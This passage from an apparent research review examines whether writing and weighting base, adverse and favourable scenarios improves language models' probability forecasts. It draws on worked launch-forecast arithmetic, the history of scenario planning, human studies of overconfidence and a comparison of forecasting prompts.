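No published method for language models appears to use a base, an adverse and a favourable case in exactly this way, but each step is already used in business planning, finance or the prompts that researchers give to forecasting models.

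### From the question to a forecast

For the launch question, which the model answers in early April, the steps could look like this:

1. Fix the question and the date. "Will the product be on sale by 30 June?" works because anyone can check the answer on 1 July. "Will the launch go well?" doesn't.
2. Name the drivers, the few uncertain things that would change the answer most. Here they are the date of the regulator's approval and whether the factory stops for more than two weeks.
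3. Write three cases that exclude one another and leave nothing out. In the base case, approval comes between 11 May and 10 June and the factory has no long stoppage. In the favourable case, approval comes by 10 May, again without a long stoppage. The adverse case is everything else: later approval, no approval or a long stoppage.
4. Weight the cases, for example 55% for the base case, 30% for the adverse one and 15% for the favourable one.
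5. Judge the outcome within each case. The chance of a launch by 30 June might be 70% in the base case, because packaging and shipping can still go wrong, 15% in the adverse case and 95% in the favourable one.
6. Multiply each weight by the chance in that case, and add the results.
7. Compare the total with a base rate, meaning how often similar launches happened on time.

The sixth step applies the law of total probability:

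P(launch) = Σ P(case) × P(launch | case)

= 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.95

= 0.385 + 0.045 + 0.1425 ≈ 0.57

This calculation has the same form as the average over many traces, but the weights are the model's own estimates of how likely each case is. The April answer of 95% equals the chance in the favourable case, so it would follow from these estimates only if that case were certain.

The third step is easy to get wrong. If the cases were "the regulator is late" and "the factory stops", both could happen, and the sum would count some futures twice. If the three cases leave something out, such as the firm cancelling the product, the weights add up to 100% only because the forecaster has ignored it. One fix is to add a fourth case for everything else. If the forecaster gives that case a weight of 10% and a 20% chance of a launch, and scales down the other weights to make room, the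 forecast falls to about 54%.

The cases also have to describe what drives the outcome, not the outcome itself. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt to imagine scenarios in which the event does or doesn't occur, and another that starts from a future in which it definitely has occurred. If one case is "the product launches" and the other is "it doesn't", the chances of a launch in them are 100% and 0%. With a weight of w on the first case, the calculation is w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0 = w, so the final probability is just the weight. Such a prompt might still help a model find reasons it had missed.

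For the last step, suppose half of comparable products launched by their announced date. A forecast of 57% is then close to the base rate, and the start of production in March might justify the difference. If only one in five launched on time, the model should either explain what makes this firm so different or revise its numbers. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training forecasting agents, instructs the agent to consider scenarios and their probabilities, to ask what would have to be true for the forecast to be wrong, and to move away from the base rate only as far as the evidence justifies.

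Other prompts put the base rate first. The one in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) has the model start from how often past mergers were completed, then weigh the good and bad signs for the current one. This order keeps a persuasive story from shaping the first estimate. But once the base rate has influenced the weights, it can't serve as an independent check at the end.

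### How much the weights matter

With the chances of 70%, 15% and 95% unchanged, different weights give very different forecasts:

| Base | Adverse | Favourable | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 30% | 15% | 57.3% |
| 70% | 15% | 15% | 65.5% |
| 40% | 45% | 15% | 49.0% |
| One third | One third | One third | 60.0% |
| 15% | 5% | 80% | 87.3% |

Moving ten points of weight from the base case to the adverse case lowers the forecast by 5.5 points, because the chance of a launch differs by 55 points between them. Moving ten points from the base case to the favourable case raises the forecast by only 2.5 points. Whatever the weights, the forecast stays between 15% and 95%, the lowest and highest chances in the three cases. This range is wide, so a model that has already produced a forecast can often choose weights that match it.

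### When the forecast is an amount

If the question is how many units the firm will sell this year, leaving out scenarios also makes the range of likely results too narrow. Variance measures spread. It is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Suppose the forecaster expects the following sales, in thousands:

| Case | Weight | Average sales | Standard deviation within the case |
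|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55% | 100 | 15 |
| Adverse | 30% | 40 | 15 |
| Favourable | 15% | 150 | 15 |

The overall average is 89.5. The law of total variance divides the spread around it into two parts:

total variance = average variance within the cases + variance between the cases' averages

The variance within each case is 15² = 225. The variance between the averages is

0.55 × (100 − 89.5)² + 0.30 × (40 − 89.5)² + 0.15 × (150 − 89.5)² ≈ 1,345

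The total variance is about 1,570, which gives a standard deviation of about 40. A forecaster who considers only the base case includes the 225 but leaves out the 1,345, which is 86% of the variance. If sales within each case follow a bell curve, the forecaster's 95% range would run from about 71,000 to 129,000 units. Across all three cases, sales would land in that range only about 54% of the time.

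The opposite mistake is to treat 40, 100 and 150 as the only possible results, which ignores the variation within each case. This matters less here, because the standard deviation only falls from 40 to 37.

Project planners have used three numbers in a similar way since the late 1950s, when the US Navy's Polaris missile programme introduced a scheduling method called PERT. For each task, a planner gives an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic duration, and calculates:

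expected duration = (optimistic + 4 × most likely + pessimistic) / 6

If the packaging will most likely take 4 weeks but could take anywhere from 2 to 12, PERT gives an expected duration of (2 + 16 + 12)/6 = 5 weeks. This is longer than the most likely duration because a delay could add eight weeks, while good luck could save only two. PERT fixes the weights in advance, so the planner doesn't have to judge how likely a delay is, but a reliable supplier and an unreliable one get the same weights.

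### Scenarios for testing a plan

Scenario planning began without probabilities. As Millett (2009) recounts in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, Herman Kahn and colleagues at the RAND research institute wrote scenarios in the 1950s to show the US Air Force how a nuclear war could start. Planners at General Electric and Shell later adapted the idea for business. General Electric's team assigned probabilities to its four scenarios by intuition, but Pierre Wack's team at Shell refused to use probabilities because numbers would have made the scenarios look like forecasts.

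Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes how planners at Shell's French company in 1970 built four scenarios from two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market. The scenarios were of little help to managers. Wack complains that most scenarios only put numbers on obvious uncertainties, such as an oil price of $20 or $40. Base, adverse and favourable cases could easily have the same problem. For example, a favourable case that says only "approval comes early" gives no reason why approval would come early.

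Shell's planners then studied what each oil-producing country wanted and could do, which helped them separate open questions from what was already settled. Wack compares this to heavy rain on the upper Ganges, after which one can predict trouble downstream several days ahead. For the launch, the equivalent would be finding out how long the regulator may legally take and how many applications are ahead of this one. That could rule out some of the dates in the three cases.

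One of Shell's 1972 scenarios shows how scenarios can expose a hidden assumption. It described what would have to happen for oil supply to keep up with demand, and Wack's team called it the "three-miracles" scenario. The first miracle was in exploration. Shell's staff gave a 30% chance of finding the necessary reserves in each oil region, but only a very small chance of finding them in all regions at once. With just three independent regions, the chance would be 0.3³, or under 3%, by the same arithmetic as for the five steps of the launch. Wack used the staff's low estimate to discredit the scenario, although he refused to put probabilities on scenarios in general.

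Testing a plan often doesn't require weights. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025) describe a chemical company that tested its supply-chain plans for Asia against four scenarios in about 2011. By 2014, projects that worked in most of the scenarios had gone ahead smoothly, while the company was suspending those that suited only one. Similarly, a shop could ask whether it would survive if the new product came three months late. It would need a good description of that case to answer, but wouldn't need to know how likely the case is.

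Bank stress tests work the same way. A supervisor such as the US Federal Reserve describes a severe recession and estimates whether each large bank would still have enough capital. The result applies to that recession, regardless of how likely it is. Probability still matters when the supervisor chooses the scenario, because a bad enough recession would ruin any bank.

In *FORESIGHT-9*, Luo, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested four AI trading systems on past data and in nine market scenarios. A team of AI agents wrote the scenarios, each of which ran from July 2026 to the end of 2035 and centered on a crisis such as an energy blockade or a pandemic. The agents also estimated how plausible each scenario was, but the researchers did not use those estimates as weights. The system that did best on past data came first in only one of the nine scenarios. That is a good reason to distrust the historical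 ranking, but the average return over nine crises is not a forecast of what an investor will earn.

### Scenarios with weights

Opponents of assigning probabilities to scenarios argue that this makes forecasts look more precise than they are, and that it draws attention to the likeliest scenario when an unlikely one may be the most dangerous. Planning teams can also usually agree on which scenarios are plausible, but rarely on how probable they are. Millett replies that people don't treat unweighted scenarios equally anyway, because they favour the ones that interest them, which often fit their wishes. Millett also argues that having to state a probability makes people explain their assumptions. The evidence for this reply is Millett's experience from more than 100 projects, most of which used a method with probabilities. It doesn't include a comparison of forecasts with outcomes.

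Much of this dispute is about what the scenarios are for. The shop that wants to know if it could survive a delay doesn't need to weight them, but anyone estimating how likely a launch is must either weight them or treat them as equally likely.

Banks also use scenario probabilities in their accounts. The accounting standard IFRS 9, which many banks have applied since 2018, requires them to report expected loan losses as a probability-weighted amount. Banks often use a base case with at least one better and one worse case, though the standard doesn't prescribe three. Suppose a bank expects losses of 10 million in its base case, 40 million in the adverse case and 6 million in the favourable case. With the launch weights (55%, 30% and 15%), it would report 5.5 + 12 + 0.9 = 18.4 million. Using only the base case would hide the uncertainty and also understate the expected loss, because losses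 are 30 million higher in the adverse case but only 4 million lower in the favourable one.

Finding good weights is harder than using them. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Federal Reserve's staff presented scenarios and probabilities side by side without linking them. The staff described how a financial recession might unfold without saying how likely it was, and estimated the risk of a downturn without saying what might cause it. Staff at the New York Fed did weight their scenarios, but they chose the weights by judgement, as a language model would.

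Adrian and colleagues propose a method called Scenario Synthesis. Each scenario has its own distribution of possible growth rates, and a separate forecast provides a distribution for the economy as a whole. The method weights the scenarios so that their mixture is as close as possible to that overall distribution. A poor match suggests that the scenarios are missing a risk. The Fed's December 2007 scenarios included a credit crunch, but as a set they covered the risk of a severe downturn poorly, and the weights depended heavily on which overall forecast the researchers used. The December 2018 set did much better.

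A base rate is a much weaker guide to the weights than a full distribution. If the chances in the three launch cases are right and the overall chance should be 50%, weights of about 64% for the base case, 36% for the adverse case and 0% for the favourable case give that total, but so do weights of 0%, 56% and 44%. The base rate can show that a set of weights gives an implausible total, but not which weights are wrong.

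### Distinct cases that still leave something out

Scenarios can sound different but describe the same future. In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) turn the requirement that scenarios be distinct into a rule a computer can check. An analyst lists the drivers, and two scenarios count as different only if at least one driver has a different value at the end. For example, it doesn't matter whether an oil cartel splits before or after a war breaks out, because both sequences end with a divided cartel and a war.

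Abdelwahed and colleagues call a scenario "plausible" if it can happen, even if it's unlikely. Every event has to be possible under the analyst's rules, and every action has to make sense for whoever takes it. A cartel may impose an embargo, for example, if that serves its aims. The program doesn't rank the scenarios by likelihood.

The main example is a simplified version of Shell's exercise with two drivers, which are whether the cartel stays united and whether the region stays at peace. These give four possible outcomes, but with a limit of three events the program finds only two scenarios. In one, war breaks out and the united cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits, peace holds and the economy grows. The program excludes a divided cartel in a region at war because that would take four events. It also excludes a united cartel at peace, because Shell expected this and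 every scenario has to challenge the organisation's expectations.

So these scenarios are distinct, but they don't cover all the possibilities, and they leave out the base case by design. This suits managers who want to prepare for surprises. A forecaster who gave the two scenarios weights adding up to 100% would give no chance to the future everyone expected.

Abdelwahed and colleagues also tried the program on possible wars among six countries, starting from data for 1 January 2021. It found eight scenarios with up to five events each, and all three wars that broke out among these countries over the next five years appeared in the set. The researchers published this after the wars, so hindsight may have influenced their rules. The scenarios also have no weights, so we can't tell from them how likely any of these wars was.

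### Related methods for language models

*DeLLMa* (2024) describes a method for making decisions with a language model. The model first lists the relevant unknowns. For a shop deciding whether to order stock, these might be the launch date and the demand. The model then estimates how likely their different values are and scores each action in each situation, and the method picks the action with the highest expected score. The method includes most of the scenario procedure, but it has no fixed set of three cases and returns a decision instead of a probability.

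In *BIRD* (2024), a language model names the relevant factors in ordinary words and makes rough judgments about them. The method uses these to fit a Bayesian network, an explicit model of how the chance of the outcome depends on the factors. The paper reports that the resulting probabilities were 30% better than those the model gave when asked directly. Like scenario-based reasoning, *BIRD* has the model judge the parts and uses a formula to combine them, but the parts are whatever factors the model names rather than three overall scenarios.

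### Matching the steps to the causes

Each step of the procedure answers at least one proposed cause of overconfidence, but none of them removes its cause completely.

| Proposed cause | Step meant to counter it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The trace follows only one future | Write three cases | All three share an assumption |
| The text treats uncertain steps as settled | Name the drivers and judge the outcome within each case | Steps that aren't drivers still look settled |
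| The first guess locks in | Weight the cases before judging the outcome | The base case repeats the first guess |
| The model mentions alternatives but neglects them | Combine the cases by formula | The alternatives get tiny weights |
| A detailed story hides how often such events happen | Check against a base rate | The comparison uses the wrong group of past events |

If models settle too early on a few lines of thought, as Guan and colleagues propose, writing three cases is the most direct remedy. But models can list alternatives and still neglect them, as with the bicycle's flat tyre, so the later steps matter too. A formula makes this neglect visible because the model must write down a weight for each alternative.

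Welch and colleagues found that the more often a trace mentioned an answer, the higher that answer's token probability tended to be, even when the answer was wrong. A trace with three cases would mention both a launch and a delay, which might weaken this effect. But once the trace contains the sum 0.385 + 0.045 + 0.1425, the model only has to copy the total, so the token probability of "57" would still not indicate how likely a launch is.

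The procedure also adds no facts beyond those in the model's training data and prompt. If the regulator has already announced a two-month backlog and neither source includes it, three careful cases can all be wrong.

### What the arithmetic can't correct

The weights are verbalised guesses, like the original 95%. The procedure replaces one guess with five, because the model must estimate three chances and two weights, which determine the third weight. If the errors are unrelated, some of them may cancel. But a model that is slightly too optimistic about everything might move ten points of weight from the adverse case to the base case and add ten points to the chance of a launch in both cases. The forecast would rise from 57% to 71%, although no single number looks unreasonable.

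The cases aren't independent opinions either. If one model writes all three in a single trace, the adverse case comes after the base case and depends on its wording, so both may take the shipping for granted. Running the model several times only partly helps. The system in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* takes the median of five forecasts, which reduces the influence of an odd run. But all five use the same evidence, so an error in it can affect them all.

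The formula does make the numbers coherent, meaning they obey the rules of probability. Someone whose numbers are incoherent, such as a 57% chance of a launch and a 50% chance of no launch, should be willing to pay 107 for a pair of bets that together always return 100. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asks models how likely a value is to fall within a range on a future trading day, how likely it is not to, and how likely several such events are to happen together. Some prompts also contain an irrelevant remark, such as that the user's phone battery is at 70%, which shouldn't change the forecast.

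But coherent forecasts can be badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred products a 57% chance of launching on time and a 43% chance of not doing so. The two probabilities add up to 100% even if only 30 of the products launch on time, so the error can be found only by comparing the forecasts with the outcomes.

The procedure also doesn't always produce a less extreme forecast. A model that would have answered 60% directly might assign probabilities of 20% to the base case, 5% to the adverse case and 75% to the favourable case, and arrive at 86%. A less extreme forecast isn't always better, since the original 95% may have been right.

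Thinking about extremes can even backfire. Schoemaker's 1995 article *Scenario Planning*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, presents scenario planning as a remedy for overconfidence and tunnel vision. But Schoemaker warns in a note that when people have to give reasons for extreme outcomes, their confidence ranges may shrink because they don't believe the reasons. A model could likewise write an adverse case, rate it as implausible and then give the launch a higher probability than before.

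## Does imagining scenarios make people better calibrated?

The idea that scenarios reduce overconfidence comes from research on human judgment, and so does Schoemaker's warning that they can increase it. In experiments, people who imagine one outcome usually become more confident that it will happen, and imagining a second outcome often reverses the effect. There is much less evidence that people's probability estimates then match how often events happen.

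### How one story raises confidence

A late launch is at least as likely as a late launch caused by the regulator, because the first includes the second. Psychologists call rating the more detailed event as more likely the conjunction fallacy.

Professional forecasters can also judge an event more likely when a possible cause is added. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate, although both events together can't be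 more likely than the suspension alone.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are to happen together. The first probability is high, and it pulls up their estimate of the second. They also warn against relying mainly on scenarios to estimate probabilities. A plan like the five-step launch succeeds through one sequence of likely steps, which makes a good story, but it can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely.

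A story can also raise confidence without a logical error. Koehler's review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), concludes that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an early study from 1977 in which participants read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why a particular event, such as suicide, might have happened later in the patient's life. They knew that the event was hypothetical but still rated it as more likely afterwards.

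Koehler's explanation is that people temporarily assume the possibility is true and check how well it fits the evidence. This changes what information they look for and how they judge it, so they give less attention to the alternatives. This resembles the lock-in theory of reasoning traces, in which a model's first hypothesis shapes everything it writes afterwards.

### Listing reasons against an answer

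If people neglect the evidence against their answer, making them write it down should help. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested this in *Reasons for Confidence* with two-option general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. In their first experiment, 68 of 73 paid volunteers gave usable answers. Each person answered ten questions normally. For ten more, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option before choosing one and stating their confidence.

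| | Normal answers | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Share right | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Overconfidence fell by 6.3 points, or more than two thirds. About four of those points came from more correct answers and only about two from lower confidence, although the increase in correct answers was small enough to be due to chance.

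In a second experiment, 200 people chose an answer first and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Overconfidence fell from 9.8 to 9.4 points with a supporting reason, from 7.4 to 5.2 with a contrary reason, and from 6.7 to 5.7 with both. Koriat and colleagues conclude that only the contrary reason helped, because only its improvement in calibration was statistically significant.

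That conclusion is a little too strong. The part of the Brier score that comes from poor calibration fell by 0.006 in the group that wrote only a contrary reason and in the group that also wrote a supporting one. The experiment supports asking for contrary reasons, but it doesn't show that adding a supporting reason spoils the effect.

People also found contrary reasons hard to write. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people in that group from the main analysis because they had written only or mostly supporting reasons. Even people who wrote contrary reasons seemed to make little use of them. In the first experiment, participants rated the strength of each reason. Their confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, and hardly at all with the strength of the reasons against it. Language models that list alternatives but then make little use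 of them may have a similar problem.

*Categorical Confidence* (1983), a later report from the same research group, suggests that such procedures may work simply by hinting to people that they should change their numbers, without giving them a better sense of what they know. Someone who responds to the hint would lower their confidence in right and wrong answers alike. In the first experiment by Koriat and colleagues, a measure of how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones doubled, from 0.009 to 0.018. This increase too could be chance, so the data can't rule out the possibility that people were only responding to a hint.

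### Explaining a second outcome

Unlike a list of reasons, each scenario describes a different outcome or a different way of reaching the same outcome. Hirt and Markman tested whether a second explanation undoes the effect of the first. In their most realistic experiment, 115 baseball fans read about the seven teams in a division of the 1993 major league season. Most of them then explained how the Montreal Expos might win the division, and some went on to explain how another team might win. All the fans then estimated the Expos' chance of winning.

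| What people explained | Average chance given to the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a St. Louis Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Chicago Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team they chose | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Florida Marlins win | 64% |

Explaining why the Expos might win raised the estimate of their chances by 23 points, and explaining why another plausible team might win removed most or all of that increase. Explaining a win by the Marlins, a new team that almost everyone expected to finish last, hardly reduced it. Imagining an adverse case that nobody believes could be just as ineffective.

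The second explanation also seems to have made people consider more possible outcomes. Those who explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs moved the Philadelphia Phillies up in their predicted rankings, although nobody had asked them to explain a Phillies win. The Phillies were leading the division at the time, so they were an easy alternative to think of.

The second outcome doesn't have to be the opposite of the first. In another experiment, 307 students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, then estimated the correlation between taking risks and success in the job. Those who had explained only why risk-takers do better estimated 0.65, and those who had explained only why they do worse estimated −0.17. Students who also explained a different relationship, or the absence of one, estimated about 0.3, as did those who had explained nothing. In a third experiment, with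 548 students and an invented football match, explaining both a narrow win and a convincing win by the same team was enough to counter the effect of explaining only one outcome.

These results show that a second explanation can cancel the bias caused by the first, but not that it makes people calibrated. Hirt and Markman compared their participants with people who had explained nothing, and those people could be wrong too. The firefighters' records showed no relationship between risk and success, but people who had explained nothing still estimated it at about 0.3. The baseball fans who had explained nothing ranked the Phillies slightly above the Expos on average. If they also gave the Phillies at least a 46% chance, at most 8% was left for the other five teams.

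### Imagining a bad case and ignoring it

Baseball fans may not care much whether the Expos win, but people usually hope their own plans succeed. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (2000), Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues asked students when they would finish a piece of coursework due within three weeks.

In the first experiment, 78 students described a best case, a worst case or a realistic one. The realistic descriptions were much more like the best cases than the worst ones. They mentioned an average of 0.5 possible problems, compared with 5.9 in the worst cases. Students who wrote a worst case said they would finish 0.7 days late if it came true, but they predicted they would actually finish 1.4 days early, about the same as everyone else. Of the 75 students who later reported when they had finished, none had expected to miss the deadline, but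 15 missed it.

The third experiment is closer to the scenario procedure for the launch, because some of its 99 students wrote both a best and a worst case. The rest wrote no scenarios. The table gives the average number of days before the deadline.

| Group | Best-case date | Worst-case date | Prediction | Actual finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case first | 2.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Worst case first | 3.4 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
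| No scenarios | – | – | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Neither the predictions nor the finishing dates differed significantly between the groups. The students finished roughly a day later than they had predicted, with or without scenarios, and writing the worst case first didn't help. Their predictions followed their best cases closely and had little relation to their worst cases, even though the worst-case dates were more accurate on average.

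In their second experiment, Newby-Clark and colleagues tested whether the worst cases had been too far-fetched to affect predictions, like a Marlins victory. They let students describe any three different ways the work could go. The later descriptions were less extreme than the worst cases in the first experiment, but the students' predictions still followed their first description. A fourth experiment, about income tax returns, varied how plausible and how optimistic the scenarios were. Optimistic scenarios had more influence when they were more plausible, but pessimistic ones had little effect however plausible they were.

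The fifth experiment suggests that motivation leads people to disregard pessimistic scenarios about their own tasks, because they did take such scenarios into account when they predicted how long someone else would take. A manager who hopes for a June launch might therefore ignore an adverse case that an outside analyst would take seriously.

These experiments measure optimism more directly than calibration. A student who names a date before the deadline may still see a 20% risk of missing the deadline. If all 75 students saw that risk, they should expect 15 of them to finish late. The students' dates were too early on average, but nobody asked them for probabilities, so we can't tell how overconfident they were. The students also didn't weight their scenarios or combine them by formula, the steps meant to stop a forecaster from ignoring a scenario.

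### Whose scenarios, and how many?

Experiments on confidence itself have had conflicting results. In 1993, Schoemaker reported two experiments on how scenarios affect the ranges people give for uncertain amounts, and two on whether people's beliefs are coherent. Schoemaker concluded that scenarios seem to work by using one bias against another. A detailed story makes an unlikely future feel more likely than it should, which can offset people's tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. But the two errors may differ in size, so the correction could be too small or too large.

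According to Newby-Clark and colleagues, considering several scenarios made people less confident in Schoemaker's experiments but more confident in a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek. They note that confidence fell in studies where people wrote their own scenarios and rose where researchers supplied them. This may be because people find their own scenarios more plausible and relevant, but the explanation is tentative because the studies also differed in other ways. The effect on accuracy is even less clear. Newby-Clark and colleagues cite one study in which scenarios improved predictions, one in which predictions got worse, and two, including Schoemaker's, in which scenarios made no difference.

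*Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers* (Koehler and Harvey) offers some related evidence. In its first experiment, people who had to identify countries were less confident in their answers than observers who judged the same answers, possibly because producing an answer brings to mind rival answers that reading one doesn't. The difference was much smaller when the answers were dates of historical events.

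Giving people scenarios can also make their forecasts worse. In 2019, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal reported that providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios could harm both people's forecasts of product demand and the production decisions they based on those forecasts.

Asking people for more alternatives of their own can backfire too. In a 2002 experiment by Sanna, Schwarz and colleagues, people who knew how a historical conflict had ended listed either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. Those asked for ten found the task difficult and then rated the real outcome as more inevitable than those asked for two did. They apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives. The experiment was about hindsight, but a forecaster who struggles to think of a tenth way for a launch to fail could draw the same conclusion.

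Having several good explanations can also make people feel that they know enough. Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, had people explain why employees at a burger chain were stealing food. Thinking of several explanations made people more willing to wait and look for information, but the researchers also found signs that people with several good explanations felt less need for more data.

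### Why the parts can add up to more than 100%

Support theory, which Tversky and Koehler published in 1994, explains how the description of an event affects its judged probability. According to the theory, people compare the strength of the evidence that each description brings to mind, which the theory calls its support:

judged probability of A rather than B = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

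Suppose "the product launches by 30 June" has a support of 6 and "it doesn't" has a support of 4. The judged chance of a launch is 6/(6 + 4) = 60%, and the chance of no launch is 40%.

"It doesn't" covers three possibilities: the regulator causes the delay, production causes it, or something else does. Naming these parts reminds people of problems they hadn't considered, so the parts can have more total support than the whole had. This is the unpacking effect. The table uses invented support values for a forecaster who judges each possibility separately against a general description of everything else.

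| Possibility | Its support | Support for "anything else" | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch by 30 June | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Late because of the regulator | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| Late because of production | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Late for another reason | 1.5 | 8.5 | 15% |
| Total | | | 120% |

Exactly one of the four outcomes must happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. The forecaster gave the three kinds of delay a total of 60%, but gave "no launch" only 40% when judging it as a whole.

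The effect can push a forecast in either direction, even when the forecaster has learned nothing new. If the question names all three kinds of delay, their combined support is 6.5 and the chance of a launch falls to 6/(6 + 6.5) = 48%. If it instead divides the launch into "on the announced date" and "later in June", each with a support of 4, the chance rises to 8/(8 + 4) = 67%.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock found this effect in political experts. After the experts worked through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. The more open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, inflated their probabilities the most. They could imagine many futures, and each became more believable as they thought about it.

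The launch procedure makes the weights add up to 100%, which removes the contradiction but may leave the bias. Dividing all four numbers in the table by 1.2 lowers the chance of a launch from 60% to 50%. That might be an improvement, but it happened because the forecaster divided the delay into three parts and left the launch whole. A set of scenarios with two bad cases and one good case could lower the chance of a good outcome in the same way.

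### Which conditions could carry over to a language model

The most promising human result for the scenario procedure is that people make fewer mistakes about a combined event when they first estimate one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher number for the second question, which is impossible. When another group first estimated how many of the men were over 55, only 31% made this mistake. Asking about 100 men instead of percentages reduced the error rate to 25%, and doing both reduced it to 11%.

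The weights in the launch procedure have a similar effect, because the forecaster must estimate how common each case is before judging the outcome. This benefit depends on writing down the parts and relating them correctly, which a model can also do. Asking about 100 similar launches instead of the probability for a single launch might help.

Alternatives probably have to be plausible for models as well. A model could dismiss an adverse case as implausible, just as the baseball fans dismissed the Marlins. An adverse case based on delays that have affected similar products would be harder to dismiss. But the experiments on coursework show that plausibility isn't enough when people want a particular outcome. A model that forecasts a firm's launch is more like the outside observer in the fifth experiment, since it has no deadline of its own to meet. It could still have learned to write optimistically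 about plans from people who were hopeful about theirs.

Other human results depend more on memory and effort. Sanna and colleagues' explanation requires people to notice how hard it is to think of alternatives. A model can produce ten fluent alternatives, so there is little reason to expect the same effect. A long list could still inflate the estimated probability of some possibilities by unpacking them. It may also matter less to a model's estimates whether it generated a scenario or was given one, since it processes both as text in its context. But a model might treat a scenario in the user's prompt as a sign that the user considers it likely.

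Hints could matter more for models than for people, because developers train models to follow instructions. A prompt that asks for an adverse case may suggest that a lower number is expected. As with prompts that ask for flaws, the model might then just become less confident about everything. Researchers could check for this by including events that are almost certain to happen.

Any improvement could also come from the comparison with past events. Newby-Clark and colleagues describe an earlier study that had some success in making students' predictions more realistic. Students were told to say when they would finish if they finished at their usual time, and then to imagine how that might happen. Newby-Clark and colleagues point out that the improvement could have come from remembering past work, from imagining the scenario, or from both. The same is true of the launch procedure, which includes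 a base rate as well as three cases. To find out whether the cases themselves help, researchers would have to compare the full procedure with a prompt that provides only the base rate.

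## Do scenario prompts improve language models' forecasts?

In the closest published test, scenario prompts made little difference. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, by Schoenegger, Jones, Tetlock and Mellers, compares 37 prompts with a control prompt that asks only for a probability. Two of the 37 ask for scenarios, and others ask for a base rate or step-by-step reasoning. The study therefore comes close to the comparison missing from the human experiments.

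The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, all now out of date. Each model answered 100 yes-or-no questions once with each prompt, at a temperature of zero. One question was whether the company X would declare bankruptcy in 2024. The answers became known in December 2024, between five months and more than a year after the models' training data ended. The models couldn't search for news, so they built their scenarios from old information.

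The main scenario prompt instructs the model to "imagine different scenarios where the event does or does not occur" and then say how they affect the forecast. The other prompt, called a premortem, begins, "It's one year from now and the outcome has definitely occurred." The model explains what led to that outcome, then does the same for a future in which the event didn't happen. The one-year horizon is odd because the questions had less than a month to run.

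Neither prompt requires the model to estimate how likely each scenario is, or how likely the event would be in that scenario. The study therefore tests whether imagining outcomes helps, not whether the full launch procedure does.

These are the results for the most relevant prompts. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement over the control.

| Prompt | Average distance of forecasts from 50% | Change in Brier score |
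|---|---|---|
| Control | 13.4 points | – |
| Scenarios | 14.7 points | −0.007 |
| Premortem | 15.4 points | −0.008 |
| Base rate first | 15.9 points | −0.011 |
| How many of 100 similar cases | 15.2 points | −0.014 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 17.2 points | −0.011 |
| Warning about overconfidence | 13.7 points | 0.000 |
| Bayesian updating | 19.9 points | +0.030 |
| Five answers, then pick the best | 17.5 points | +0.033 |

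Only the two harmful prompts at the bottom differed significantly from the control after the researchers corrected for testing so many prompts. Step-by-step reasoning scored 0.004 better than scenarios, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.005, so the study doesn't show which is better.

A simpler analysis gave better results for some prompts, with significant improvements from the base-rate prompt, the prompt about 100 similar cases, and a prompt that asks for a general principle first. The scenario prompts still showed no significant improvement in the corrected test. The simpler analysis treats all forecasts as independent, but four models that answer the same question often make the same mistake, so the main analysis is more reliable.

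### Were the bolder forecasts worse?

Step-by-step reasoning moved the forecasts 17.2 points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the control. The scenario prompt moved them only slightly further than the control. This fits the suspicion that a chain of thought makes a model more confident and that scenarios limit the effect. But a forecast far from 50% is only a fault if the evidence doesn't justify it, and the more confident forecasts had, if anything, slightly better Brier scores.

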